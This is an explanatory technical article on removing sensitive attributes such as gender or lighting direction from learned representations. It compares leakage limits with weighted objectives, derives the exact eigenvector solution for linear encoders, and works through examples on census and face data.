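# Removing sensitive information from learned representations: the trade-off with task utility, as a constraint and as a weighted objective

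## Encoders that must serve one task and hide one attribute

An encoder is a function that turns a data record x into a set of numbers z, the representation, which other models use in place of the record. The designer usually wants z to keep the information that helps with some task, and sometimes also wants it to leave out a sensitive attribute. A bank may want a credit model whose decisions do not depend on gender, and a person who posts photographs may want to stop software from recognising the faces in them. The first goal is fairness and the second is privacy, but the mathematics is much the same. The useful and sensitive information tend to overlap, so removing the sensitive information also removes some of the useful information.

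A common test case is the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), a file of 48,842 records from the 1994 United States census. Each record has 14 features, including age, education and occupation. The task is to predict the target attribute, y, which is whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. Researchers often use gender (the "sex" column) as the sensitive attribute, s.

The encoder maps x to z, the target predictor estimates y from z, and the attacker, which many papers call the adversary, estimates s from z. During design, the attacker stands in for unknown outsiders, and its success estimates what they could learn from z. An encoder is good if the predictor does well and the attacker does badly even after the designer has fitted both as closely as possible. If the attacker is poorly trained, its failure doesn't show that z hides s.

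### Why deleting the gender column does not hide gender

Dropping the sensitive attribute's column from the data is known as fairness through unawareness. *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work that this generally does not prevent discrimination, because other variables carry the same information.

In the Adult data, the "relationship" column alone partly reveals a person's sex. It gives the person's place in the household, and two of its six values are Husband and Wife. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts and colleagues (2024) counted 19,715 male husbands and 1 female husband, and 2,328 female wives and 3 male wives. Predicting the more common sex for each value of the column is correct for 77.2% of the records, compared with 66.8% for always predicting "male".

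That gain of ten points understates the problem. The column almost always reveals gender for the 45% of people listed as a husband or a wife, but the other four values are mixed and pull the average down. Average measures of association obscure this difference. For example, Weerts and colleagues report a mutual information of only 0.271 between the two columns, on a scale where 0 means independent and 1 means interchangeable. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) tests each value of a feature separately and finds that Husband is a proxy (a stand-in) for male and Wife is a proxy for female.

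Deleting the relationship column as well doesn't help much either. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness, give the example of visits to Pinterest, which correlated slightly with being female. One such feature reveals little about a person's gender, but a browsing history contains many of them, and together they can identify gender with high accuracy. If the designer removes a gender column that the model relied on, the retrained model will use the redundant information in the remaining features and arrive at essentially the same function.

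After deleting a sensitive column, a designer still has to look for proxies for it. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) describes a bank that removes gender from the Adult data, trains a decision tree on the rest, and then has to search the tree for parts that act as proxies for gender. Repairing those parts generally reduces accuracy. Deleting more columns also reduces accuracy, since each one contains some information about income. An encoder can be more selective, keeping combinations of columns that are informative about income while discarding combinations that are informative about gender.

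### Two ways to state the problem

Stating the problem exactly requires a measure of how well the predictor and the attacker do. The simplest is the mean squared error, which is the squared difference between the guess and the truth, averaged over all records. The sensitive attribute s is 1 for women and 0 for men. An attacker that sees nothing does best by always guessing the overall average (0.33 in the Adult data), which gives a mean squared error equal to the variance of s, 0.222. An attacker that sees the relationship column can instead guess the share of women among people with the same value in that column. On the counts above, this reduces its error to 0.129. The difference, 0.093, is the part of the variance that the column explains, about 42% of the total.

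Now suppose the attacker can use only linear models, which multiply each number in z by a weight and add the results and a constant. Let J_s be the smallest mean squared error a linear model can reach when predicting s from z, and J_y the smallest it can reach when predicting income, y, from z. Leakage is the variance of s that the best linear attacker explains, u_s = Var(s) − J_s. Utility is the variance of y that the best linear predictor explains, u_y = Var(y) − J_y. The designer wants u_y high and u_s low, which means J_y low and J_s high.

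Sadeghi, Yu and Boddeti (2019), in *On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning*, set out two ways to combine these aims. The constrained problem puts a limit on leakage:

minimise J_y, subject to J_s ≥ α.

Here the designer chooses α, the smallest acceptable attacker error. A higher α allows less leakage. For gender in the Adult data, α can go up to 0.222, where the attacker does no better than a constant guess. Setting α at 0.2 allows leakage of up to 0.022, about a tenth of the variance of s, which rules out an encoder that passes the relationship column through unchanged.

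The weighted problem, also called the Lagrangian problem, puts both errors into one sum:

minimise (1 − λ) J_y − λ J_s.

The designer now chooses a number λ (lambda) between 0, where only utility counts, and 1, where only leakage counts. In between, λ determines how much leakage the designer will accept for one more unit of utility. The limit is one unit of leakage at λ = 0.5 and three at λ = 0.25.

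The designer can set the permitted leakage in advance by choosing α, or the rate at which utility is traded for lower leakage by choosing λ. The loss of utility is known only after the encoder is built, and with λ so is the amount of leakage. Every solution of the weighted problem with λ below 1 also solves the constrained problem for some α, but a solution of the constrained problem may not solve the weighted problem for any such λ.

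### The trade-off frontier

Every possible encoder can be plotted as a point, with utility on the horizontal axis and leakage on the vertical axis. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022) draw such a plane in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* for predictors and attackers of any form, and its corners have the same meaning for linear ones. An encoder that outputs a constant is at the bottom left, because it leaks nothing and is of no use. An encoder that passes x on unchanged is at the top right. The top left corner represents an encoder that keeps everything about s and nothing about y. The ideal encoder would be at the bottom right, with full utility and no leakage.

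If y and s depend on each other, there may be no encoder that achieves full utility with no leakage. In the extreme case where y and s are the same variable, any gain in utility is an equal gain in leakage. Ordinary data fall between this case and full independence.

The encoders that exist fill a region of the plane whose lower right edge is the trade-off frontier, or Pareto frontier. On the frontier, utility cannot increase without more leakage. An encoder above it is wasteful because another encoder offers the same utility and leaks less. The frontier runs from the most useful encoder among those that leak as little as possible to the least leaky encoder among those that lose no utility.

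The two formulations pick a point in the region differently. In the constrained formulation, α sets a horizontal line at height Var(s) − α, and the solution is the point farthest to the right on or below that line. In the weighted formulation, λ sets the slope of a line, (1 − λ)/λ. The designer slides this line towards the lower right, and the solution is the last point in the region that it touches.

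### From fair prototypes to trained attackers

The idea of learning a representation under these two competing aims goes back to *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013). The paper describes a setting in which an impartial party, perhaps a regulator, builds the encoder, and a vendor receives only the representations and may train any classifier on them. The encoder assigns each person probabilistically to a small set of prototypes. Training minimises a weighted sum of three penalties: for differences between the groups in how they are distributed over the prototypes, for information lost about the original record, and for errors in predicting the target.

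That training used no attacker, since the first penalty measured the group difference directly. On the Adult data, the probability of being assigned to any given prototype differed between men and women by at most 0.0027 at test time. To test the vendor's role, Zemel and colleagues also used a representation built for income to predict age, which they had removed from the inputs. Accuracy fell by less than 7% compared with a predictor trained on the raw records, while the gap between men and women in positive predictions shrank by more than 97%.

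In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey (2015) replaced the prototypes with neural networks and the fixed penalty with an attacker. Training alternates between adjusting the encoder and predictor to lower a weighted loss and adjusting the attacker to get better at finding s. This lets the encoder produce far richer representations, and the measure of leakage adapts as the encoder changes. But the procedure is a heuristic with no guarantee of convergence. Edwards and Storkey note that it needs a balance, because an attacker that is too strong leaves the encoder with weak gradients (the signals that steer training), and one that is too weak gives it uninformative gradients.

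Around the same time, Jihun Hamm approached the problem from the perspective of privacy in a series of papers from 2015 to 2017. In *Minimax Filter* (Hamm, 2016), the encoder is a filter that people apply to their own data before releasing it, and the attacker may try to infer their identity as well as an attribute such as gender. Hamm also minimises a weighted sum. Hamm mentions a hard constraint on privacy as an alternative but sets it aside because of the computation it requires, since one standard way of solving it amounts to solving the weighted problem repeatedly with a changing weight. This leaves open which formulation better expresses what a designer wants.

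*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) starts from the case in which third parties with unknown objectives use the representation.

Sadeghi and colleagues then returned to the simplest version, in which all three players are linear, and solved the weighted problem exactly. Other researchers had proposed linear privacy filters in 2012, and Hamm had already reduced the linear squared-error case with a representation of a given size to an eigenvalue problem, a standard computation in linear algebra. The 2019 solution also determines the best size and gives bounds on the achievable utility and leakage.

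### What makes the linear case worth studying

A linear encoder multiplies x by a matrix and returns fewer numbers than it received. If it had as many independent outputs as inputs, an attacker could reverse the multiplication and recover all of x. Three concepts from linear algebra and statistics describe what a linear encoder keeps.

The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive if they tend to rise together, negative if one tends to fall as the other rises, and zero if there is no linear relation between them. With linear models and squared error, the variances and covariances of the data determine J_y and J_s for every linear encoder.

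Whitening multiplies the inputs by another matrix so that each new input has variance 1 and zero covariance with the others. The total variance they explain is then the sum of the variances that each one explains. We write c_y for the vector of covariances between the whitened inputs and y, and c_s for the vector of their covariances with s.

The last notion is projection. The rows of the encoder's matrix span a subspace, such as a line or a plane within the space of inputs, and the projection of a vector onto that subspace is its nearest point there, like a shadow cast straight down. Writing P for the projection onto the encoder's subspace, the result of Sadeghi and colleagues for a single target and a single sensitive attribute becomes

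u_y = ‖P c_y‖² and u_s = ‖P c_s‖².

Utility is the squared length of the task vector's projection onto the subspace encoded in z, and leakage is the same quantity for the sensitive attribute's vector. Both depend only on the subspace, because a predictor or an attacker can undo any reversible mixing of the numbers within z.

Suppose there are two whitened inputs, and c_y and c_s lie 60 degrees apart. The encoder keeps a single direction. If it keeps the direction of c_y, it retains all the utility and a quarter of the leakage. If it keeps the direction at right angles to c_s, it removes all the leakage and retains three quarters of the utility. At 30 degrees the trade-off is much worse, because keeping all the utility also keeps three quarters of the leakage, and removing all the leakage leaves only a quarter of the utility.

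Real data are seldom this simple, and a nonlinear attacker may find information that a linear one misses. Still, the linear case is a good place to begin, partly because it can be solved exactly. With deep networks, nobody can compute the best possible attacker for a given encoder, so a disappointing trade-off may come from the data or from training that got stuck. In the linear case, there are formulas for the best predictor, the best attacker, and the best encoder for a given λ. On the Adult data, the linear encoder of Sadeghi and colleagues compressed the 14 inputs to a single number. A classifier predicted income from that number with 84.1% accuracy, against 85.0% from the raw records. A small neural network trained as the attacker predicted gender with 67.4% accuracy, no better than always guessing the more common gender. The encoder gave the gender column a weight close to zero, which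 has nearly the same effect as deleting it, so the rest of the protection had to come from how the encoder weighted the other columns.

The other reason, a practical one, is that a linear encoder can sit on top of a large network that someone else has already trained. The designer freezes the network, treats its output features as x, and fits only the final matrix. Sadeghi and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes that fall into 20 broader groups. Their encoder took 64 features from a pre-trained image network and had to preserve the broad group while hiding the exact class. These aims conflict because the exact class determines the group.

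## The exact solution for linear encoders

Sadeghi and colleagues first prove that utility and leakage depend only on the subspace that a linear encoder keeps, so designing the encoder means choosing a subspace. They then rewrite the weighted problem so that it can be solved by finding the eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix, which is a standard computation.

### Why only the subspace matters

Suppose the inputs x are already white and have mean zero, and y is a single number with mean zero. The encoder computes z = Θx, where the matrix Θ has one row for each number in z. The predictor's guess is a weighted sum of the numbers in z, and therefore also of the original inputs. Write v for the vector of weights on the inputs. The mean squared error of the guess v·x is

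E(y − v·x)² = Var(y) − 2 v·c_y + ‖v‖² = Var(y) − ‖c_y‖² + ‖v − c_y‖².

The first step uses the whitening, which makes the variance of v·x equal to ‖v‖². The second completes the square, so that the encoder and the predictor affect only the last term, the squared distance between v and c_y.

By changing its weights, the predictor can move v to any point in the subspace that the rows of Θ span, and nowhere else. The point in that subspace closest to c_y is the projection P c_y. By Pythagoras' theorem the remaining squared distance is ‖c_y‖² − ‖P c_y‖², which gives

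J_y = Var(y) − ‖P c_y‖².

This is Lemma 1 of Sadeghi and colleagues for a single target, and it amounts to u_y = ‖P c_y‖². Replacing y with s in the same steps gives J_s = Var(s) − ‖P c_s‖².

The general version covers inputs that are not white and attributes with several components. To whiten x, the designer factors the input covariance matrix as C_x = QᵀQ and multiplies x by the inverse of Qᵀ. If y has several components, such as one zero-or-one column per category, the total error is the sum of their errors, and the vector c_y becomes a matrix C_xy with one column per component. The squared length of c_y then becomes the sum of the columns' squared lengths.

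An encoder therefore cannot hide a number in z by shrinking it, because the attacker can scale it back up. Unless the encoder also adds noise or rounds its output, it has to drop a direction or tilt the subspace away from that direction.

### The cone around the sensitive direction

With Lemma 1, the limit J_s ≥ α in the constrained problem becomes

‖P c_s‖² ≤ Var(s) − α.

The length of the projection P c_s is the length of c_s times the cosine of the angle between c_s and the subspace. A limit on leakage therefore sets a minimum angle between the two. The directions within this angle of c_s form a cone around c_s, which the encoder's subspace may touch but not enter. Maximising utility means bringing the subspace as close as possible to c_y under this constraint.

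With three inputs, the constraint can be pictured as a cone. If c_y lies outside the cone, the encoder can keep the line through c_y and lose no utility. It can also keep any plane that contains this line and does not cut into the cone. If c_y lies inside the cone, the best line is the one on the cone's surface nearest to c_y, and the plane that touches the cone along this line gives the same utility. Raising α widens the cone until, at α = Var(s), the encoder can keep only directions perpendicular to c_s.

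The picture also shows that the problem is not convex, which makes it hard for ordinary optimisation methods. In a convex problem, the average of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable, and a search that only moves downhill cannot end in a poor local optimum. Here, if c_s = (1, 0), the single-row encoders (1, 3) and (1, −3) each leak a tenth of the variance of s that the inputs explain, but their average, (1, 0), leaks all of it.

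Sadeghi and colleagues prove that the weighted objective is not convex either, by evaluating it along a straight line in the space of matrices. A shorter argument is that the errors J_y and J_s lie between zero and the variances, so the objective is bounded, and a convex function that is bounded over the whole space must be constant.

The objective is also not differentiable. Shrinking the row (1, 3) towards zero leaves the subspace and both errors unchanged until the row is exactly zero. The encoder then outputs a constant, and all utility and leakage vanish. This jump comes from the formula for P, which uses the pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the matrix inverse that changes abruptly when a matrix loses a dimension. So even in the simplest case, where every player is linear, training by small gradient steps has no general guarantee of finding the best encoder.

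### Turning the problem into eigenvectors

The way round these difficulties is to search over subspaces instead of matrices. Substituting Lemma 1 into the weighted objective gives

(1 − λ) Var(y) − λ Var(s) + λ‖P c_s‖² − (1 − λ)‖P c_y‖².

The encoder has no influence on the two variances. For the rest, choose unit vectors at right angles to each other that span the subspace. The squared length of a projection is the sum of the squared components along these vectors, so the objective splits into separate contributions. Keeping a direction g adds

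λ (g·c_s)² − (1 − λ)(g·c_y)²

to the objective. This is the net cost of keeping g, its weighted leakage minus its weighted utility. In matrix form the net cost is gᵀBg, with

B = λ c_s c_sᵀ − (1 − λ) c_y c_yᵀ.

For attributes with several components, B = λ C_xs C_sx − (1 − λ) C_xy C_yx, where C_sx and C_yx are the transposes of C_xs and C_xy.

An eigenvector of B is a direction that B stretches or flips without turning, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Since B is symmetric, it has d eigenvectors at right angles to each other, where d is the number of inputs. The net cost of an eigenvector of length 1 is its eigenvalue.

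If the encoder keeps i dimensions, its subspace contains a share of each eigenvector, between 0 and 1, and the shares add up to i. The objective to be minimised is the sum of the eigenvalues, each multiplied by its eigenvector's share. This sum is smallest when the eigenvectors with the i smallest eigenvalues have a share of 1 and the others have a share of 0. Sadeghi and colleagues take this step from known results on trace minimisation.

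The last step is to choose i. Including an eigenvector of B lowers the objective if its eigenvalue is negative and raises it if the eigenvalue is positive. The optimal encoder therefore whitens the inputs and keeps only the eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues. If z can have at most r dimensions and more than r eigenvalues are negative, the encoder keeps the eigenvectors with the r most negative ones. This is the global optimum for the given λ, although other matrices that span the same subspace do equally well.

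Including eigenvectors with an eigenvalue of exactly zero doesn't change the objective. In the doctoral thesis *Invariant Representation Learning via Functions in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, which restates the derivation, Sadeghi (2023) leaves them out because a smaller encoder is less likely to contain sensitive information that an attacker could use. This matters a great deal at λ = 0, where every direction unrelated to y has an eigenvalue of zero, however much it reveals about s.

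The thesis also describes the solution as an extension of supervised principal component analysis. Ordinary principal component analysis keeps the directions along which the data vary most, and the supervised form keeps those most related to a target. The extension is the term with λ, which adds an attribute to discard.

### How many numbers z needs

The signs of B's eigenvalues determine the size of z, which designers of neural encoders usually choose by trial or habit. A direction orthogonal to every column of C_xy adds no utility, so it cannot lower the objective. B therefore has at most as many negative eigenvalues as y has independent components. For a single yes-or-no target, such as income in the Adult data, z needs only one number.

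With more than one target, the size of z can change with λ. Suppose there are two whitened inputs and two targets. The first target has covariances (1, 0) with the inputs, and the second has (0, 0.8). The sensitive variable s is identical to the second input, so c_s = (0, 1). The matrix B is diagonal. Its eigenvalue for the first input is −(1 − λ), which is negative for every λ below 1. Its eigenvalue for the second input is λ − 0.64(1 − λ), which is negative only for λ below about 0.39. Below that value, z consists of two numbers. Above it, the encoder drops the second input, and z can no longer linearly predict the second target.

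*On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning* (Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti, 2021) extends the analysis beyond the linear case with a broader measure of dependence. The solution again comes from an eigenvalue problem in which the signs of the eigenvalues determine the size of z. On New York census records, with four categories of employment as the target and age as the sensitive attribute, the best size was 3 at λ = 0 and never increased as λ rose. A size of 3 is expected at λ = 0 because the four employment categories are coded as zero-or-one columns that always add up to 1, so only three are independent.

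When the encoder is a deep network, *Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers* (2021) keeps exact formulas for the predictor and the attacker but trains the encoder step by step. The theory then gives only an upper limit on the best size for the representation.

*From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) removes a linear subspace from the output of image encoders to hide identity. The designer controls the trade-off between privacy and utility by choosing how many directions to remove. The paper cautions that this removal gives a guarantee only against linear attackers. The solution of Sadeghi and colleagues has the same limitation.

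### Computing the encoder from data

In practice the designer has a sample of n records and replaces the true covariances with sample averages. If some inputs are exact combinations of others, or if there are more inputs than records, the sample covariance matrix has no inverse and the whitening step fails. The supplement to the paper by Sadeghi and colleagues gives a version that avoids this failure by describing the data with a set of independent directions and solving the same eigenvalue problem in those directions. Many encoders then produce the same z on the training records, and the method uses the one with the smallest weights because it is less sensitive to noise.

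Whitening and finding the eigenvectors each take on the order of d³ operations, where d is the number of inputs, and estimating the covariance matrix of the inputs takes on the order of d²n. For the 64 features of a pre-trained network, d³ is about 262,000, which any computer can handle easily. For raw images with tens of thousands of pixels, the computation becomes demanding. Trying another value of λ takes less computation, because the covariances and the whitening can be reused and only the eigenvectors of B have to be found again.

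The effect of the weight λ also depends on the units of y and s. Recording y in units ten times smaller makes its values ten times larger and its term in B a hundred times larger, so the same λ puts far more emphasis on utility. The example below avoids this by first scaling both attributes to variance 1.

### An example with two inputs

Let x consist of two whitened inputs, x₁ and x₂. The sensitive attribute is the first input, s = x₁, and the target is y = 0.6 x₁ + 0.8 x₂. Both have variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.6. The covariance vectors are

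c_s = (1, 0) and c_y = (0.6, 0.8).

At λ = 0.5, utility and leakage count equally. The two terms of B are

0.5 c_s c_sᵀ = [0.5, 0; 0, 0] and 0.5 c_y c_yᵀ = [0.18, 0.24; 0.24, 0.32],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Subtracting gives

B = [0.32, −0.24; −0.24, −0.32].

The eigenvalues are +0.4 and −0.4. The encoder keeps the eigenvector for −0.4, which is (1, 3)/√10, so z = (x₁ + 3x₂)/√10. Its utility is

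(0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3)²/10 = 0.9,

and its leakage is 1²/10 = 0.1. The encoder keeps 90% of the variance of y and leaks 10% of the variance of s. The eigenvector it discards, (3, −1)/√10, has these figures the other way round.

The encoder still gives some weight to x₁, the sensitive attribute itself, because y also depends on x₁, and a small amount of it improves the prediction more than it helps the attacker. The best predictor of y from z is 0.3 x₁ + 0.9 x₂. Compared with the true formula for y, it halves the weight on x₁ and slightly raises the weight on x₂ to make up for part of the loss.

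Other values of λ turn the encoder's direction through the angle between c_y and the vertical axis:

| λ | Direction kept | Variance of y kept | Variance of s leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.60, 0.80) | 100% | 36% |
| 0.25 | (0.48, 0.88) | 98% | 23% |
| 0.5 | (0.32, 0.95) | 90% | 10% |
| 0.75 | (0.14, 0.99) | 77% | 2% |
| close to 1 | (0, 1) | 64% | 0% |

Allowing a little leakage preserves much more utility than removing all of it. Giving up 2% of the variance of y lowers the leakage from 36% to 23%, and giving up 10% lowers it to 10%. Eliminating the remaining leakage means giving up another 26 percentage points of utility.

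The same geometry appears in semiconductor metrology. In *Quantifying Side-Channel Leakage in Public Metrology Releases*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) ask what chip makers can publish about the roughness of their printed patterns without revealing the recipe used to make them. They choose a statistic that the protected quantity does not affect or, less strictly, the one that keeps the most utility within a limit on leakage.

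### The four end points of the frontier

The table's top and bottom rows are the two ends of the trade-off frontier. Each end has a target error and an attacker error, which makes four numbers. Sadeghi and colleagues give formulas for all of them, so a designer can work them out from the covariances before building any encoder. For a single target and a single sensitive attribute they are:

| End point | Meaning | Formula | In the example |
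|---|---|---|---|
| γ_min | Smallest target error of any encoder | Var(y) − ‖c_y‖² | 0 |
| α_min | Largest attacker error without any loss of utility | Var(s) − (c_s·c_y)²/‖c_y‖² | 0.64 |
| α_max | Largest attacker error of any encoder | Var(s) | 1 |
| γ_max | Smallest target error without any linear leakage | Var(y) − ‖c_y‖² + (c_s·c_y)²/‖c_s‖² | 0.36 |

The errors γ_min and α_min both come from the encoder for λ = 0, while γ_max and α_max come from the limiting encoder as λ approaches 1. At λ = 1 itself, utility has no weight and B has no negative eigenvalues, so the rule of keeping only negative eigenvalues gives an encoder that outputs a constant. This encoder leaks nothing, but it discards utility that could have been kept without adding leakage. In the example, its target error is 1, compared with 0.36 for the encoder that keeps x₂.

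Despite the name, attacker error can fall below α_min. In the example, an encoder that passes on both inputs has full utility and an attacker error of zero, because the attacker can read s directly. An encoder that keeps only the direction of c_y discards whatever the target does not need, which raises the attacker error to 0.64 without reducing utility. Sadeghi's thesis argues that this second encoder is the right reference point, since nobody who cares about leakage would choose the first.

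A limit α below α_min has no effect on the best achievable utility, and no encoder can meet a limit above α_max. Removing all linear leakage reduces the best achievable utility by γ_max − γ_min, which is 0.36 in the example. If this reduction is small, there is little reason to settle for partial protection.

The designer computes all four values from a sample, so they depend on which records it contains. If the sample is small, its covariances can be far from the true ones, and the attacker's error on new data may then fall outside the range from α_min to α_max.

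When c_y and c_s are at right angles, c_s·c_y = 0, so α_min = α_max and γ_min = γ_max. The frontier is then a single point with full utility and no linear leakage.

### Recognising faces without revealing the light

The Extended Yale B face experiment comes close to this favourable case. The data are photographs of 38 people, lit from the upper right, lower right, lower left, upper left or front. The target is the person's identity and the sensitive attribute is the direction of the light. Light direction is not private information, but the task is a convenient test of whether an encoder can remove one attribute and keep another.

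Sadeghi and colleagues used the same split as earlier studies, with 190 training images, five for each person, and 1,096 test images. A classifier given the output of their linear encoder identified the person in 81% of the test images. An attacker identified the lighting direction in 21%, compared with 20% for guessing among the five directions. With 1,096 test images, a one-percentage-point difference is well within chance variation.

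For comparison, *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (Roy and Boddeti, 2019) reports that logistic regression, a linear classifier, reached 78% accuracy for identity and 96% for lighting on the original data. The linear encoder thus removed nearly all the information the attacker could use about the lighting, without reducing identification accuracy.

Roy and Boddeti's method, MaxEnt-ARL, trains a neural encoder against a neural attacker. It rewards the encoder for making the attacker's probabilities as equal as possible (maximising their entropy). Most adversarial methods reward the encoder when the attacker gives a low probability to the true answer, which can leave the attacker's other probabilities informative. MaxEnt-ARL identified the person in 89% of the test images, eight percentage points more than the linear encoder, but the attacker found the light direction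 in 40% of them, twice the rate of guessing.

That leakage was avoidable in principle, because the direction of the light is independent of who is in the picture. Roy and Boddeti point out that both goals can reach their optimum together when the attributes are independent. An encoder that recognised each person perfectly could output only the identity. The remaining 40% is therefore due more to the encoder and its training, or to the small number of training images, than to a conflict between the two goals.

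Even when y and s are independent, a linear encoder can lose utility, because the angle between c_y and c_s also depends on the inputs. If the only input is the sum of two independent attributes, for example, the encoder cannot keep one and hide the other. This is much less of a problem for photographs, which have many pixels. The light direction, coded as five zero-or-one columns, has only four independent components, so removing its linear trace eliminates at most four dimensions.

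The linear encoder's lower accuracy on identity probably comes more from its simplicity and the small training set than from removing the lighting information. When Sadeghi and colleagues swapped the two sets, training on 1,096 images and testing on 190, accuracy on identity rose to 86% and the attacker's accuracy fell to 20%. The larger training set is the natural explanation for the rise, though part of the rise could be chance because there were only 190 test images.

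They also reversed the roles, making the light direction the target and identity the sensitive attribute. With the original split, a classifier then found the light direction in 94% of the test images, and an attacker identified the person in 3%, about what random guessing among 38 people would achieve.

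## A limit on leakage compared with a weight on leakage

A designer who knows how much leakage is acceptable would prefer to set the limit α, but the exact solution for linear encoders takes the weight λ as its input. Trying different values of λ until the leakage is right works only if some λ gives the best encoder within the limit. Every solution of the weighted problem with λ below 1 also solves the constrained problem for some α. However, the best encoder for a given α may not solve the weighted problem for any λ, even when the encoder, the predictor and the attacker are all linear. In that case, searching over λ cannot find it.

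### From a weight to a limit

For any λ below 1, let G be an encoder that minimises (1 − λ) J_y − λ J_s, and let α = J_s(G) be its attacker error. The claim is that G has the smallest target error of all encoders with an attacker error of at least α.

To prove it, take any other encoder H that meets this limit, so that J_s(H) ≥ α. Since G minimises the weighted objective, H cannot do better on it:

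(1 − λ) J_y(G) − λα ≤ (1 − λ) J_y(H) − λ J_s(H).

Collecting the target errors on one side and the attacker errors on the other gives

(1 − λ) [J_y(H) − J_y(G)] ≥ λ [J_s(H) − α] ≥ 0.

The last step holds because H meets the limit. Dividing by 1 − λ, which is positive, gives J_y(H) ≥ J_y(G). So no encoder within the limit has a smaller target error than G, as Sadeghi and colleagues set out to show.

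Only the division step requires λ < 1. The claim can fail at λ = 1, because a constant output then solves the weighted problem even if another encoder has more utility and no more leakage.

If λ is also above 0, the inequality shows that the encoder G is on the trade-off frontier. If an encoder H meets the limit and has the same target error as G, the left side is zero, so J_s(H) must equal α and H leaks exactly as much as G. At λ = 0 this argument does not hold, and a solution may leak more than necessary.

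The proof holds for deep networks as well as linear models, and for any measure of the two errors, not only squared error, provided that G is the best encoder for its λ. Training rarely guarantees this, but if the weighted objective at G is within δ of its minimum, the same steps show that the target error of G is within δ/(1 − λ) of the best possible under the limit. This bound is 2δ at λ = 0.5 and 10δ at λ = 0.9.

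The result is a case of an older theorem about allocating resources, from Everett (1963), *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*. Suppose a planner gives each resource a nonnegative weight and chooses the plan that maximizes the payoff minus the weighted sum of resources used. That plan also has the highest payoff of all plans that use no more of any resource than it does. The payoff can be any real-valued function on any set, with no need for derivatives or convexity.

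Here the payoff is utility and the resource is leakage. Dividing the weighted objective by 1 − λ shows that a unit of leakage lowers the objective as much as losing λ/(1 − λ) units of utility. This ratio is 1 at λ = 1/2 and 2 at λ = 2/3.

Everett called the method "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is a true one, though he acknowledged that it may not find one for every problem. A later letter to the same journal, *A Note on the “Fail-Safe” Properties of the “Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method”*, objected to the term. It argued that in simple problems where only the objective is non-convex, each priced problem is easy to solve, but there seems to be no way to combine the solutions into even a reasonable approximation of the one the planner wants. The objection is to the hope that solving enough priced problems will eventually solve the original one, not to the theorem.

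### Where a straight line cannot reach

The reason for the difficulty is visible in a plot with utility on the horizontal axis and leakage on the vertical axis. Solving the weighted problem amounts to sliding a straight line towards the lower right until it reaches the last attainable point, so that the whole attainable region lies on one side of the line. If the edge of the region curves inward between two points, the line stops at one of those points and never touches the edge between them. The constrained problem can still reach that part of the edge, because its solution is the point farthest to the right on or below the horizontal line that marks the leakage limit.

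An example with two whitened inputs, x₁ and x₂, shows this happening with linear encoders. The target and the sensitive attribute each have two components:

y = (2x₁, x₂) and s = (√2 x₁, x₂).

The errors are sums over the components, so the total variance is 4 + 1 = 5 for y and 2 + 1 = 3 for s. Keeping x₁ adds 4 to utility and 2 to leakage. Keeping x₂ adds 1 to each.

For the weighted problem, the matrix B from the exact solution is diagonal, with eigenvalue 6λ − 4 for x₁ and 2λ − 1 for x₂. The encoder keeps the inputs with negative eigenvalues. Below λ = 1/2 it keeps both, with utility 5 and leakage 3. Between 1/2 and 2/3 it keeps only x₁, with utility 4 and leakage 2. Above 2/3 it keeps nothing. At λ = 1/2 and λ = 2/3, the encoders on either side have the same objective value, and no other noiseless linear encoder (one that multiplies x by a matrix and adds nothing random) matches them.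 The weighted problem therefore produces only leakages of 3, 2 and 0.

Now suppose that the designer will accept a leakage of at most 1.5, which means setting α = 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. Keeping both inputs leaks too much, so z can contain only one number. If the encoder keeps the direction (cos θ, sin θ), then

u_y = 4 cos²θ + sin²θ = 1 + 3 cos²θ,

u_s = 2 cos²θ + sin²θ = 1 + cos²θ.

The limit requires cos²θ to be at most 1/2, and utility is highest when cos²θ equals 1/2. The best encoders keep either diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2 or (1, −1)/√2, with utility 2.5 and leakage 1.5.

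No λ makes either diagonal optimal. Compared with an encoder that outputs a constant, keeping a diagonal changes the weighted objective by 1.5λ − 2.5(1 − λ) = 4λ − 2.5, which is an improvement only if λ is below 0.625. Keeping x₁ changes the objective by 6λ − 4, so the diagonal is better than x₁ only if λ is above 0.75. Since no λ meets both conditions, the constant encoder or the one that keeps x₁ is always better than the diagonal.

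Relying on λ can sacrifice a lot of utility. Of the three encoders obtainable from the weighted problem, only the constant one stays within a leakage of 1.5, and its utility is zero, even though another encoder meets the limit and keeps half of the utility. A program that adjusts λ to hit the limit would never settle, because the leakage jumps between 2 and 0 at λ = 2/3.

### The duality gap

The weighted problem is still useful here, because it gives a bound on what any encoder can achieve. Let μ = λ/(1 − λ) be the price of leakage, and define

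q(μ) = the minimum over all encoders of J_y + μ(α − J_s).

For an encoder that meets the limit, α − J_s is zero or negative, so the second term cannot raise the total. The minimum q(μ) therefore cannot exceed the target error of any encoder within the limit. Each weight μ gives such a lower bound, and computing it requires solving only one weighted problem, because μα is a constant.

The dual problem is to find the multiplier μ that gives the highest lower bound. In the example with α = 1.5, the bound is 1.5 at μ = 1, 2 at μ = 2, and 0.5 at μ = 3. The maximum is at μ = 2, which corresponds to λ = 2/3, the switching point where keeping x₁ and keeping nothing tie.

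The best noiseless linear encoder within the limit has a target error of 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. The duality gap is the difference between this error and the best bound, 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. In terms of utility, the dual problem gives an upper bound of 3 for any linear encoder within the limit, and the diagonal reaches 2.5.

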